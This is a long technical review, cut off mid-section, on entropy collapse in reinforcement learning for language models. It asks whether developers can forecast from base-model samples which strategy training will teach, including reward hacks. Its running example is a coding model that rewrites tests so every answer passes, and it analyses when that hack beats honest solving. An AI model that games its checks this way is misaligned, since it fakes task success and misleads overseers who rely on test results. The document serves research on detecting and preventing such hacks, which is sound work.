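# How entropy collapse affects forecasts of RL-learned strategies made from base-model samples

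## Entropy collapse and what a strategy forecast is

In reinforcement learning (RL), a language model writes answers to a prompt, a grader scores them, and an update to the model's parameters makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers usually apply RL to a model already trained on a large body of text, and often on worked examples too. In mathematics and programming, the grader is usually a program that compares a final number with the known result or runs code against tests. Researchers call this RL with verifiable rewards.

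A grader of this kind checks the result but not how the model reached it. Code can pass its tests because it is correct, or because the model rewrote the tests. A strategy is a class of answers that approach the task in the same way, and a reward hack is a strategy that earns reward without doing the intended task. Before a run starts, developers can sample answers from the model, identify the strategies that appear, score them with the planned grader and predict which one training will teach. If they predict a reward hack, they could fix the grader before the model learns to exploit it.

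Forecasting is difficult because training soon stops drawing on the variety that the forecaster saw in the base model's samples. Within the first few hundred updates, and sometimes the first fifty, the model often narrows to a few kinds of answer that earned reward early, which is called entropy collapse. Opinions differ on how this affects a forecast. It might make the winning strategy easier to predict, make the outcome depend on early luck, or make forecasting impossible without modelling the training run itself.

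### How training on graded answers works

GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, is the most common algorithm in this literature. For each prompt the current model writes a group of answers, typically eight or sixteen. Each graded answer is a rollout, and the model, seen as a probability distribution over answers, is the policy. The grader gives every rollout a reward r, and GRPO turns the reward into an advantage by comparing it with the rest of the group. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, write it as

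A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose two answers out of eight pass and earn 1, while the other six earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each passing answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. Every token (a word or piece of a word) gets its answer's advantage. The update raises the probability of the tokens in the passing answers and lowers that of the tokens in the failing ones. The updated model writes the next batch, and the cycle repeats for hundreds or thousands of steps. If all eight answers pass, or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the group contributes nothing to the update, so Cui and colleagues filter such groups out.

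The update is a sum over the sampled answers, each weighted by its advantage. A strategy that no sampled answer uses adds nothing to that sum, however high its reward would have been. A strategy with a base rate of 5%, meaning that 5% of samples from the starting model use it, is missing from a group of eight answers with probability 0.95⁸, or about two-thirds.

Its probability can still drift as a side effect of updates on other answers. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2026) derived this effect for single tokens in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*. When the sampled token has a positive advantage, the update pushes each alternative token down in proportion to its own current probability. When the advantage is negative, the push is upwards.

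Answers also share the model's parameters, so reinforcing one can make another more likely. Huang, Xu and Li (2026) use this effect to define a strategy in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*. Two answers belong to the same strategy if an update on either makes the other more likely and both respond similarly to updates on the remaining answers. On problems from a standard mathematics test, pairs of correct answers that used the same recognizable method were far more strongly coupled than pairs that used different methods. This gives some support to forecasters, who have to sort answers by reading them. A strategy that is never sampled during training can become more likely when a similar one is reinforced, but never through its own reward.

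### Token entropy and strategy entropy

Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. A language model produces a distribution over possible next tokens at every position in an answer, and token entropy averages the uncertainty of those choices:

H_tok = −(1/T) Σₜ Σᵥ π(v | x, y₍<t₎) log π(v | x, y₍<t₎)

Here x is the prompt, T is the length of the answer, y₍<t₎ is the part already written, and π(v | …) is the probability that the policy gives to token v being next. Training software averages this quantity over many answers and prompts. With natural logarithms, entropy is measured in nats. An even choice between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69 nats, and a 99-to-1 choice has about 0.06. Even before RL, the average for a whole answer is low, commonly 0.2 to 0.4 nats, because most tokens in mathematics or code are almost determined by the tokens before them.

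For forecasting, the quantity of interest is strategy entropy. If the policy uses strategy z with probability p(z), then

H_str = −Σ_z p(z) log p(z)

and exp(H_str) gives an effective number of strategies, which is 2 for two strategies in equal use and close to 1 when a single strategy dominates. Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, show how it fits into the whole. As long as each answer belongs to exactly one strategy, the entropy of complete answers equals the strategy entropy plus the average entropy of answers within a strategy. They apply the split to correct, validly reasoned answers, but the arithmetic holds for any sorting. The figure on a training dashboard is neither part of that sum. It is a per-token average over right and wrong answers alike, and it can fall because the model makes fewer errors, because it has settled on one wording, or because it has lost a strategy.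 *DyJR* (2026), a study of ways to preserve diversity, makes the same complaint about token entropy: *DyJR* notes that it cannot tell an alternative method from a change of vocabulary.

The two quantities do diverge in practice. In *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) followed eight models through RL. In several of them, the token entropy of routine steps such as arithmetic dropped sharply, while the variety of planning phrases such as "let's try a different approach" increased. Those phrases are moves inside an answer rather than whole strategies, so the result is better evidence that token entropy is a weak gauge than it is of how many strategies survived.

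Yu and colleagues come closer to counting strategies. One of their six training objectives drove token entropy close to zero by a quarter of the way through the run, but at the end the effective number of correct solution methods was still 84% of its starting value in a 3-billion-parameter model and 86% in a 7-billion-parameter model. Token entropy also sometimes rises while answers become less varied. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) points out that a model can keep its token entropy high by randomizing among plausible tokens that don't help solve the problem.

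These retention figures are in tension with a theorem of Huang and colleagues, which states that GRPO and two related algorithms soon place nearly all of a prompt's probability on a single strategy. The theorem assumes conditions on learning rate and answer length that they take to match ordinary practice. Part of the discrepancy probably comes from different definitions of a strategy, since Huang and colleagues group answers by how they respond to updates and Yu and colleagues group them by the mathematics they contain. Run length may also explain part of it, because the retention figures come from one pass over 8,000 problems. Each setting was also run only once. In any case, near-zero token entropy is weak evidence that only one strategy is left.

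### How the collapse happens

At the start of training, a model's most likely answers are, on average, correct more often than its unlikely ones. Likely tokens are therefore sampled often and tend to have positive advantages. The update raises their probability, so the next batch contains more of them and fewer alternatives. Alternatives that aren't sampled are not reinforced, and they lose a little probability each time a sampled token gains some. Eventually the answers in a group are so similar that they all receive the same reward. The advantages are then zero, which removes most of the signal that could still change the policy.

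Cui and colleagues put this into a formula. For a small update with learning rate η, the change in entropy at a given point in an answer is approximately

ΔH ≈ −η · Cov(log π(a), π(a)·A(a))

where a ranges over the possible next tokens and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when likely tokens are also the ones with high advantage. Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, spell out the cases. Rewarding a likely token lowers entropy, and so does punishing a rare one. Rewarding a rare token raises entropy, as does punishing a likely one. Collapse means that the entropy-lowering updates keep winning. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, added up the estimated contributions step by step in a GRPO run. The total was strongly negative for about fifty steps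 and then approached zero, and token entropy itself fell over the same steps from about 0.25 nats towards nothing.

Researchers disagree about how exact the covariance formula is. Hao and colleagues found almost no correlation between Cui and colleagues' estimate and measured entropy changes, which they attribute to an assumption that entropy is uniform across the prompts in a batch. Yu and colleagues correctly predicted the direction of entropy change in 42 of 44 intervals between saved checkpoints. They used changes in the model's outputs over the full vocabulary, whereas the estimate that Hao and colleagues tested uses advantages as a stand-in for those changes. The underlying identity therefore looks sound, but the shortcut for computing it during training looks much less reliable.

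The best-known measurements of the collapse itself come from Cui and colleagues, who trained 11 models from four families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and code. They used no entropy bonus and no KL penalty, which is a charge on the policy for moving away from the starting model. On average, the first 200 of 2,400 steps used up 73% of the entropy that the run would lose and delivered 76% of the gain in test performance. By step 800 both figures were above 90%. Performance R and token entropy H followed a simple curve throughout:

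R = −a·exp(H) + b

The constants a and b depend on the model and the training data, and three RL algorithms gave the same curve. When entropy reaches zero, exp(H) equals 1, so performance cannot exceed b − a. A run that starts at 0.37 nats can therefore gain at most about 0.45a. Curves fitted to the first 36 steps of runs with the Qwen2.5 models predicted performance over the next 200 steps with an average error of about one percentage point.

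That forecast is impressive, but it predicts R, a test score, and not the strategy the model uses to reach that score. It also needs 36 steps of actual training. Cui and colleagues chose tasks with verifiable answers to avoid reward hacking. They also say their law may not be universal, because work with other models or with data from other policies had found different entropy patterns.

Later results support them. Jin and colleagues used an adaptive bonus to hold entropy near its starting level of 0.37 nats, and accuracy on a competition mathematics test kept rising and overtook that of the run whose entropy had collapsed. Yu and colleagues compared training objectives and found no stable relation between a run's entropy and its accuracy. These results show that performance can improve without a loss of entropy, but neither refutes the curve for a run without intervention.

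The law also has a theoretical interpretation. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) models training as a reweighting of strategies, in which each strategy's starting share is multiplied by a factor exponential in its average reward. Cui and colleagues' curve is a special case of this model, in which all strategies start with equal shares and there are about as many strategies just below the best as somewhat further below it. However, Liu's model uses strategy entropy while the measured law uses token entropy, so the derivation makes the curve plausible but does not fully explain it.

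### What makes entropy fall faster or slower

Entropy collapse is common in plain GRPO, and not only in mathematics. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes a search agent whose entropy collapsed at step 30. How fast and how far entropy falls depends heavily on settings such as clipping, which cuts off the update for a token once its probability has moved too far from its value when the batch was sampled. The usual limit is 20% in either direction. A rewarded token that starts at 1% reaches the upper limit at 1.2%, but one that starts at 90% can never reach it, because the limit would be 108%. The upper limit therefore mainly restricts rare tokens that did well, and making those tokens more likely would have raised entropy. Jin and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with different limits. Raising the upper limit from 20% to 28% left a final token entropy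 of 0.54 nats, compared with 0.02 at the default. Loosening the lower limit instead, which lets training further reduce the probability of rare tokens that did badly, deepened the collapse slightly.

The number of updates the training software takes from each batch may also affect entropy collapse. Updates after the first are called off-policy, because the first update changes the policy that generated the answers. In Jin and colleagues' runs, final entropy was 0.118 nats with one update per batch, 0.023 with two and 0.018 with four. Xu and colleagues used the same model and problems but saw nearly identical collapses with one update and with eight. The most likely reason for the disagreement is that they used a learning rate almost three times as high for the single-update run, while Jin and colleagues changed only the number of updates. Fewer updates per batch seem to slow the collapse,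 but a higher learning rate can cancel this effect.

The variety of the training problems also affects final entropy. The preprint of the same study (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports a final entropy of 0.118 nats after training on about 17,000 problems and 0.02 to 0.03 after training on 616, with broadly similar test scores. Training only on tokens with zero or positive advantage gave 0.015, the lowest figure in the comparison, while training only on tokens with zero or negative advantage gave 0.88. Hao and colleagues saw the same split in a similar experiment. We would expect this split from the feedback loop, since rewarded tokens are mostly ones the model already favoured.

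Fine-tuning before RL and numerical precision also affect entropy. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) reports that a model fine-tuned for 5.8 passes over its worked examples entered RL with 0.120 nats of entropy, compared with 0.227 for a model fine-tuned for one pass, and that GRPO widened the gap. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that entropy increased rapidly in a collapsed run after a fix to its numerical precision.

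Samples from the starting model can reveal the effects of earlier fine-tuning, but not those of clipping limits, updates per batch or rounding errors, because these don't change the starting model. The final entropies of 0.54 and 0.02 nats came from the same starting model, so a forecaster with only its samples would have had the same evidence in both cases.

### What a strategy forecast consists of

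A strategy forecast uses samples from the base model to predict, before training, which strategy the trained model will use. "Base model" here means the model at the start of RL, including any earlier fine-tuning. The forecaster samples multiple answers to each training prompt, using the same settings as the planned run. A human reader, a set of rules or another language model then sorts the answers by strategy. Huang and colleagues had a language model label solution methods, and *DyJR* sorted 32 database queries per question into five families. The share of answers that use a strategy estimates its base rate, and the average score those answers get from the planned grader estimates its payoff. A rule then turns base rates and payoffs into a prediction.

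Sorting answers into strategies requires judgement. Coarse classes can hide a hack among many ordinary solutions, while very fine ones contain too few answers to estimate anything. Estimates for rare strategies are unreliable however the answers are sorted. If a strategy has a base rate of 1%, a thousand samples will contain about ten answers that use it, and its payoff has to be estimated from those ten.

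The choice of rule is the contentious part, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model is being trained to write code that passes a set of tests, and it is allowed to edit the test files. In samples from the base model, 10% of answers are honest solutions, which earn an average reward of 0.8 because some contain bugs. Another 1% rewrite the tests so that anything passes, and these always earn 1. The remaining 89% fail and earn 0. The forecast is honest solving if the rule is to choose the most common strategy that earns any reward, but rewriting the tests if the rule is to choose the strategy with the highest average reward.

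If failure counts as its own class, strategy entropy starts at 0.38 nats, equivalent to about 1.5 equally used strategies. In Liu's model, strategy entropy first rises whenever the high-reward strategies start out rare. The coding case meets that condition, because both rewarded strategies begin by taking share from the failures.

"Which strategy will training teach?" can mean several things, and a forecast may be right on one and wrong on another. The simplest meaning is which strategy makes up the largest share of the trained model's answers. For the coding task, that is either honest solving or test-rewriting, and a single finished run appears to be enough to show which.

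The onset of a hack is the training step at which it reaches a stated share of rollouts, usually half. A forecaster might correctly predict that test-rewriting eventually becomes the dominant strategy but be badly wrong about whether its onset comes at step 50 or step 5,000. If it comes at step 5,000, a run that stops at step 1,000 produces a model that usually doesn't rewrite tests.

A forecast can also be a probability, such as "seven runs in ten will end in test-rewriting". Two runs with the same recipe (the same starting model, prompts, prompt order and settings) may end with different strategies because the model happens to sample different answers. No single run can confirm or refute a probability forecast, so much of the evidence on collapse is of little help in judging one. Yu and colleagues, for example, trained each model once per objective, which doesn't show whether a second run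 would have kept the same solution methods.

Finally, a forecast may concern inputs other than the training prompts, but the base-model samples and the rollouts that the grader scores all come from those prompts. A model that has learned to rewrite tests may do nothing unusual when it has no tests to rewrite, or it may look for another way to satisfy a check without doing the work. Base rates and payoffs on the training prompts are not enough to predict which will happen, so a forecast about new inputs needs samples from those inputs or a further assumption about how the strategy carries over.

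## The view that collapse makes the learned strategy easier to forecast

The most optimistic view of strategy forecasts holds that reinforcement learning selects among strategies the base model already uses, and that entropy collapse leaves only one of them. A forecaster then only has to predict which strategy remains, not the shares of several. Small errors in estimating a strategy's reward also matter less, because they change the forecast only if they change which strategy ranks first.

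Good evidence supports the first half of this view. Training rewards only answers that the model samples, and the first batches come from the base model. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) reports that several earlier studies found the same pattern. After training, a single answer is more likely to be correct, but a large set of attempts is less likely to contain a correct one, sometimes less likely than for the base model. We would expect this if training mostly moves probability between solutions the model already had.

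The second half follows from the quantity that training maximizes. If the model uses strategy z with probability p(z), and z has payoff r(z), the average reward is Σ p(z)·r(z). Moving probability from a strategy with a lower payoff to one with a higher payoff always increases this sum, so it is largest when all the probability is on the strategy with the highest payoff. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the pressure to collapse to the objective itself. If that is right, a forecaster can use the payoffs to work out which strategy the model will collapse onto before training starts.

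### Four forecasting rules

The predicted strategy still depends on the forecasting rule. In the coding example, honest solving has a base rate of 10% and a reward of 0.8, and test-rewriting has a base rate of 1% and a reward of 1.

The simplest rule is to predict the rewarded strategy with the highest base rate, which is honest solving. The argument is that common strategies are rewarded at every step, whereas only about 8% of groups of eight answers contain one that rewrites the tests. A second rule is to predict the strategy with the highest reward, which is test-rewriting, because it maximizes the average reward however rare it is at the start.

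A third rule uses best-of-n selection as a stand-in for RL. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) defines this as drawing n answers from the base model and returning the one with the highest score, with ties broken at random. The rule appeals to forecasters because they already have the samples. With pass/fail grading, all passing answers tie. Honest solutions that pass make up 10% × 0.8 = 8% of all answers and test-rewriting makes up 1%, so test-rewriting accounts for one passing answer in nine, or about 11%. Drawing more answers doesn't change this share, but it raises the chance of having a passing answer to return from 53% with eight draws to 99.8% with 64.

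The result depends on pass/fail grading. Suppose the grader gave partial credit and every honest solution scored 0.8. The average payoffs would not change, but the hack would win whenever it was drawn, which happens 8% of the time with eight draws and 63% with a hundred. As Wahi notes, whether best-of-n finds a rare exploit depends on the exploit's base rate and the number of draws. A forecaster who uses this rule therefore needs the individual scores as well as the averages.

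Best-of-n also selects only once, which limits how far it can move from the base model. The usual measure of that distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(p/p₀) over answers from the new distribution p, where p₀ is the base model. Wahi cites a proof that best-of-n stays within log n − (n − 1)/n nats, or 1.2 nats for eight draws. The base model rewrites the tests 1% of the time, so a policy that always does so is at least log(1/0.01) = 4.6 nats away, and best-of-n would need at least about 270 draws to produce it. RL has no such limit, because it repeats the selection on an updated model. If each round trained the model to imitate its passing answers, and honest solutions continued to pass 80% of the time, the ratio of test-rewriting to honest solving would grow by 25% per round, and test-rewriting would become the more common strategy in the eleventh.

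The fourth rule assumes that training includes a KL penalty and runs until the policy settles. The objective is then the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the base model. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain that developers add the penalty because a policy that drifts too far may exploit weaknesses in a learned reward model instead of improving. To find the best policy, set the derivative of the objective to zero for each answer, subject to the probabilities adding up to one. This gives log p = log p₀ + reward/β + a constant, as *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) states the same result for actions with an expected payoff, which is the form a strategy forecast needs:

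p*(z) ∝ p₀(z) · exp(r(z)/β)

At β = 0.2, honest solving has a relative weight of 0.10 × e⁴ = 5.46 and test-rewriting has 0.01 × e⁵ = 1.48, so test-rewriting has 21% of the probability that the two share. At β = 0.05 it has 85%. Reducing β by a factor of four therefore reverses which strategy is forecast to be more likely, even though the base-model samples are the same.

### Why the rules disagree

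The first two rules are limiting cases of the fourth. A heavy penalty keeps the strategies in roughly their original proportions, so the more common one remains more common, while under a light penalty the strategy with the higher payoff becomes more common. Test-rewriting becomes more common than honest solving when the payoff gap divided by β exceeds the logarithm of the ratio of base rates. In this example, that happens when 0.2/β > log 10, or β is below about 0.087.

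Huang and colleagues prove a general version of the light-penalty case: once the gap between the best and second-best payoffs is large enough relative to β, nearly all the probability goes to the best strategy. The penalty still prevents that strategy from taking all of it. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) mathematically models training with good and bad answers. In its model, an unpenalized run ends with only one of the two kinds, while any positive β leaves a stable mixture. With a small enough β, that mixture can be arbitrarily close to containing only one kind.

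Best-of-n and the KL-penalized optimum also disagree because they treat bugs differently. The fourth rule treats the reward of 0.8 as a fixed property of honest solving. With pass/fail grading, though, 0.8 is only an average, because four in five honest answers get 1 and the rest get 0. If the model can learn which attempts pass, it can drop the buggy ones and raise the average reward of honest solving to 1. Applied to individual answers, the formula gives passing honest solutions a weight of 0.08 × exp(1/β), test-rewriting 0.01 × exp(1/β), and buggy solutions 0.02. As β falls, the buggy solutions become negligible and the hack's share tends to 0.01/0.09, the same 11% as under best-of-n. Dymetman proves more generally that, with pass/fail rewards, the optimum approaches the base model filtered to its passing answers as β falls.

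| β | Hack's share of the two strategies if payoffs stay fixed | Hack's share if the model learns which attempts pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 21% | 11% |
| 0.087 | 50% | 11% |
| 0.05 | 85% | 11% |
| 0.02 | over 99.9% | 11% |

Real training probably falls between the two columns, since models learn to write fewer bugs but don't eliminate them. Dymetman also doubts that a language model would settle at the filtered distribution, even with perfect grading. A model can easily produce one valid answer every time, but it is hard for it to reproduce the base model's exact proportions across all valid answers. When β is small, any policy that passes slightly more often scores higher on the objective, however narrow it is.

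Dymetman illustrates this with a toy model that writes sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three. A sequence passes if its first and last tokens match, but the model chooses each next token based only on the previous one. At β = 0.2, the optimized model put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat a single token. At β = 0.1, it put 97% on just one of them. The filtered base model would have given about half its probability to the six valid sequences that use two different tokens. Optimization favored the sequences that the model could produce reliably by copying the previous token, an advantage not reflected in their base rates or payoffs. Test-rewriting may have a similar advantage over honest solving, because the same edit can work on many problems while each honest solution needs its own program.

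Equal rewards cancel out of the formula, so a strategy that dominates the passing answers before training also dominates them at the optimum. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* argues that a weak penalty combined with equal rewards tends to specify a concentrated target, regardless of any difficulty in reaching it. This makes forecasting easier when one strategy has a clear lead in the samples.

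The fourth rule also requires care with β. Dymetman calculates that a target of 90% passing answers corresponds to β = 0.23 if the base model passes 10% of the time and β = 0.45 if it passes half the time. The same β can thus allow very different amounts of change in different models. GRPO also divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group, so the β in a GRPO configuration file isn't directly the β in the formula. Many recent runs have no penalty.

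### A theorem about selection without a penalty

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, give the selection view a precise form for runs without a penalty. They treat the model as a mixture of fixed components, each of which is a complete way of answering prompts:

π_w(y | x) = Σᵢ wᵢ πᵢ(y | x), with wᵢ = exp(ηᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(ηⱼ)

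Training adjusts only the scores η, which determine the weights w. Component i has payoff rᵢ on the training prompts, and the whole mixture earns R̄ = Σ wᵢrᵢ. Following the exact gradient of R̄ changes each score at the rate

dηᵢ/dt = wᵢ(rᵢ − R̄)

Their Proposition 2.1 assumes that the payoffs are not all equal. First, the weight of every component that earns less than the maximum tends to zero. Second, if two components both earn the maximum, the one with the larger initial weight keeps growing relative to the other for as long as training continues.

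The proof works with vᵢ = exp(−ηᵢ), which is small when a component's weight is large. For any two components j and k, the equations give

vₖ(t) − vⱼ(t) = vₖ(0) − vⱼ(0) + (rⱼ − rₖ)·I(t)

where I(t) is the integral of 1/Z from time 0 to t, and Z is the sum of all the exp(ηᵢ). If j and k are both best paid, the last term is zero and the gap between their v's stays constant. Both v's shrink, because the best payoff is above the average. A constant gap between two shrinking numbers means that their ratio grows, which proves the second part.

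If k has a lower payoff than a component j with the highest payoff, the gap grows in proportion to I(t). Most of the proof shows that I(t) grows without limit. If it did not, every v would approach a finite value. These values could not all be positive, because the scores would then stop moving, which happens only if all payoffs are equal. So some v's would approach zero, but they can do so no faster than 1/t. Z could then grow no faster than t, so the integral of 1/Z would be infinite, contradicting the assumption that I(t) is bounded. Since I(t) is unbounded, vₖ goes to infinity and the weight of k goes to zero.

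This supports the rule of picking the strategy with the highest payoff. With payoffs fixed at 0.8 for honest solving and 1 for test-rewriting, test-rewriting eventually wins from any positive base rate, including 1%. If honest solving improves until its payoff is also 1, the second part of the proposition applies, and honest solving extends its lead because it started with ten times the weight. The proposition guarantees a single winner only when one component has a strictly higher payoff than all the others. Barzdukas and colleagues leave open whether the largest of several components with equal payoffs ends up with all the weight or only a growing majority.

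Under the natural gradient, an update that corrects for the way scores translate into probabilities, the weights follow the replicator equation from evolutionary game theory, dwᵢ/dt = wᵢ(rᵢ − R̄). Its solution is wᵢ(t) ∝ wᵢ(0)·exp(rᵢt). This is the KL-penalized optimum with t in place of 1/β, so under this idealized update, an unpenalized run that stops at time t ends where a run with penalty β = 1/t would settle. In the coding example, test-rewriting overtakes honest solving at t = 11.5, which corresponds to the crossover at β = 0.087. The forecast therefore depends on the planned length of the run even when there is no penalty.

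### The Alice and Bob experiment

Barzdukas and colleagues then tested whether RL on a real language model selects in this way. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B Instruct, a small open model from Google, on 1,500 examples of two invented characters, Alice and Bob, answering multiple-choice science questions. Each question was labeled "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B". Alice answers correctly when the label is A and refuses when it is B, and Bob does the opposite. Every answer begins with the character's name, so the strategy is visible in the text. After fine-tuning, the model answered as each character about half the time.

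The RL stage used GRPO on 480 questions labelled A, with a reward for correct answers and none for using either name. Over five random seeds, the share of answers given as Alice rose to almost 100%. Average accuracy rose from 0.40 to 0.63 on questions labelled A and fell from 0.40 to 0 on questions labelled B. Accuracy on B fell because the model now answered as Alice, who refuses those questions. The model still had the knowledge to answer them, since the two sets differed only in their labels. When the training questions were labelled B instead, Bob became the dominant character and accuracy on A fell to 0.

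Accuracy on A did not double even though Alice's share did. Barzdukas and colleagues attribute this to measuring accuracy on the model's single most likely answer, which exaggerates small imbalances between the characters. In preliminary runs with sampled answers, accuracy doubled from 0.30 to 0.60. The main result held for three other models of up to 27 billion parameters, and their accuracy on the untrained label fell to zero in every run.

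A variant without names makes the result more convincing. The researchers taught a newer Gemma model to reason in English or Chinese, and to answer correctly on A only after reasoning in English and on B only after reasoning in Chinese. They then trained it on B, rewarding only the final answer. Chinese reasoning rose from 42% to 97% of answers on B and from 40% to 95% on A, while accuracy on A fell from 55% to 11%. Training had selected the whole pattern of Chinese reasoning, including its wrong answers on A, although the grader never checked the language.

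In another variant, the components answered questions labelled with years up to a cutoff and refused later ones. The fine-tuning data contained 80% answers with a 2024 cutoff, 15% with a 2025 cutoff and 5% with a 2026 cutoff. RL on questions labelled 2025 rewarded the 2025 and 2026 cutoffs equally and did not reward the 2024 cutoff. After RL, the 2025 cutoff accounted for 81% of answers, so the ratio of 2025-cutoff to 2026-cutoff answers rose from three to one to at least four to one. The second part of the proposition predicts this increase for equally rewarded components, although one setting is limited evidence.

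These experiments show that RL can select among strategies as the theorem describes, but they are an easy test for a forecaster. Alice and Bob started equal, and Bob earned no reward on the training questions. A forecaster would pick Alice using best-of-n, the highest payoff or the KL-penalized optimum, so her win isn't evidence for any one of these methods over the others. Barzdukas and colleagues also built the strategies themselves, marked them explicitly and made them common enough to appear in almost every group. In an ordinary base model, strategies overlap, and a hack may be too rare for a forecaster to notice. The researchers acknowledge the small scale and artificial labels, and report difficulty relaxing several of the simplifications at once.

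Samples from questions labelled A would also identify Alice as the winner without revealing that she refuses on B.

### Checking entropy before training

Selection works only if the base model's samples vary, so a forecaster might first check whether they vary enough. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, an ICML 2026 workshop paper, proposes measuring the entropy of the first token of the model's answer, averaging it over 40 programming problems, and flagging the model as high-risk if the average is below 0.18 nats.

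The study applied the check to versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B fine-tuned for 1 to 5.8 passes, with three seeds per version. Longer fine-tuning raised the share of single attempts that passed before RL from 15% to 19%. During GRPO, however, peak pass@10 (the chance that at least one of ten attempts passes) was 0.806 for the least fine-tuned version and 0.481 for the most. Entropy before RL had a rank correlation of +0.69 with peak pass@10. All four versions of the comparison model, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, were above the threshold on average and improved slightly under GRPO.

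The proposed explanation is that a narrow model soon produces groups in which every answer gets the same reward. If a fraction p of answers pass, this happens in a group of eight with probability (1 − p)⁸ + p⁸, which exceeds one-half when p is below 8.3%. In one run of the most fine-tuned Qwen model, p had fallen to 2% by step 200, which would leave about 85% of groups with no training signal. The model in the coding example passes 9% of the time, so it starts just above the 8.3% threshold.

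The 0.18 threshold has weak support. The researchers set it using the Qwen results, and they claim only that lower entropy means higher risk, not that the same number applies to other models. The DeepSeek results barely test it, because the lowest-entropy version averaged 0.185 nats, still above the threshold, and did about as well as the others. The Qwen results also fit the threshold less well in a more thorough evaluation with 128 attempts per problem. The version at 0.227 nats, above the threshold, lost 0.067 in pass@10 relative to GRPO, while a version below it, at 0.163 nats, lost only 0.017.

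Raising entropy artificially did not help either. The researchers repeated the longest fine-tuning with label smoothing, which spreads some probability evenly over the vocabulary. The resulting model's best pass@10 during GRPO was only 0.214, the lowest in the study. Entropy is useful for selection only when it reflects a choice between plausible answers. Even a well-calibrated check of this kind would predict whether training improves the pass rate, but not whether the model improves it by solving problems honestly or by rewriting tests.

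### Fixed strategies, exact gradients and unlimited time

The theorem is the strongest argument for forecasting a single winner, but it relies on assumptions that ordinary training doesn't meet. One is that the components are fixed. In practice, training changes how well the model carries out each strategy as well as how often it uses it, and in the coding example, raising a payoff from 0.8 to 1 is enough to reverse the forecast. Another assumption is that every update follows the exact gradient, which includes a contribution from every strategy, however rare. Real updates use a small sample of answers, so chance can affect which strategies get reinforced.

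The third assumption is unlimited training time. When Barzdukas and colleagues' equations are solved for the coding example with payoffs held fixed, honest solving reaches 90% of answers at about t = 18. Test-rewriting rises from 1% to nearly 2% as failures become rarer, then falls back to about 1% by t = 18 and to about 0.3% around t = 500. It falls because scores change in proportion to current weights, so the more common strategy gains faster. Test-rewriting overtakes honest solving only at about t = 2,000, more than a hundred times as long as honest solving took to reach 90%. A developer who stopped the run at any point in between would have a model that solves problems honestly, even though the theorem is correct that test-rewriting eventually wins. Under the natural gradient, test-rewriting overtakes honest solving at t = 11.5. GRPO with a standard optimizer follows neither equation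 exactly, and samples from the base model can't show which one is closer.

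## The view that early chance decides which strategy wins

Real updates estimate the gradient from a small sample of answers rather than computing it exactly, so a strategy that happens to appear early gets a head start. According to the path-dependence view, that head start can decide which strategy wins, so base-model samples can at best be used to estimate each strategy's probability of winning. Entropy collapse strengthens the effect because it removes the losing strategies before later samples can correct for early luck.

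### Geodesic's toy model

Geodesic, a research group that studies how a model's state before RL shapes what RL teaches it, set out the argument in a 2026 post. Its toy model is a policy that chooses among three actions. Each action i has a score θᵢ, called a logit, and the logits determine the probabilities πᵢ by the same exponential formula, the softmax, that Barzdukas and colleagues use for their weights. The exact-gradient update is also theirs, taken in discrete steps:

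Δθᵢ = η · πᵢ · (rᵢ − R̄)

where η is the learning rate, rᵢ is the action's reward and R̄ is the policy's average reward. In a sampled run, the policy draws a group of G actions, and the update uses what the group contains:

Δθᵢ = η · (nᵢ/G) · (rᵢ − r̄)

Here nᵢ is the number of times action i appears and r̄ is the group's mean reward. This is GRPO with one update per batch and no division by the standard deviation.

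Both versions contain a feedback loop. If actions A and B earn the same reward r, they have the same advantage, but the more probable one gets the larger update. Under exact updates in continuous time, the logarithm of their probability ratio changes at the rate (π_A − π_B)(r − R̄). This rate is zero if A and B are equally probable, so they stay that way. It is positive whenever A is more probable and some worse action remains, so A's lead keeps growing, as in the second part of Proposition 2.1.

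Random sampling decides which of two equally likely actions a policy comes to favor. Geodesic started many sampled runs from one policy in which the two best actions were equally likely, and the runs ended with very different shares of the two. The shares varied less between runs with larger groups, a lower learning rate and more steps. Geodesic changed all three at once, so the comparison doesn't separate their effects, but a rough calculation does. Each update adds random error with a variance proportional to η²/G, where η is the learning rate and G is the group size, and reaching a given point in training takes a number of updates proportional to 1/η. The accumulated variance is then proportional to η/G, so halving the learning rate should reduce it about as much as doubling the group size.

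### Two strategies with equal payoffs

Suppose two strategies, A and B, each have a base rate of 5% and always pass, while the other 90% of answers fail. With groups of eight answers, 43% contain neither strategy (0.9⁸), 47% contain exactly one and 10% contain both. Only one strategy therefore earns reward in about 82% of the groups that contain at least one.

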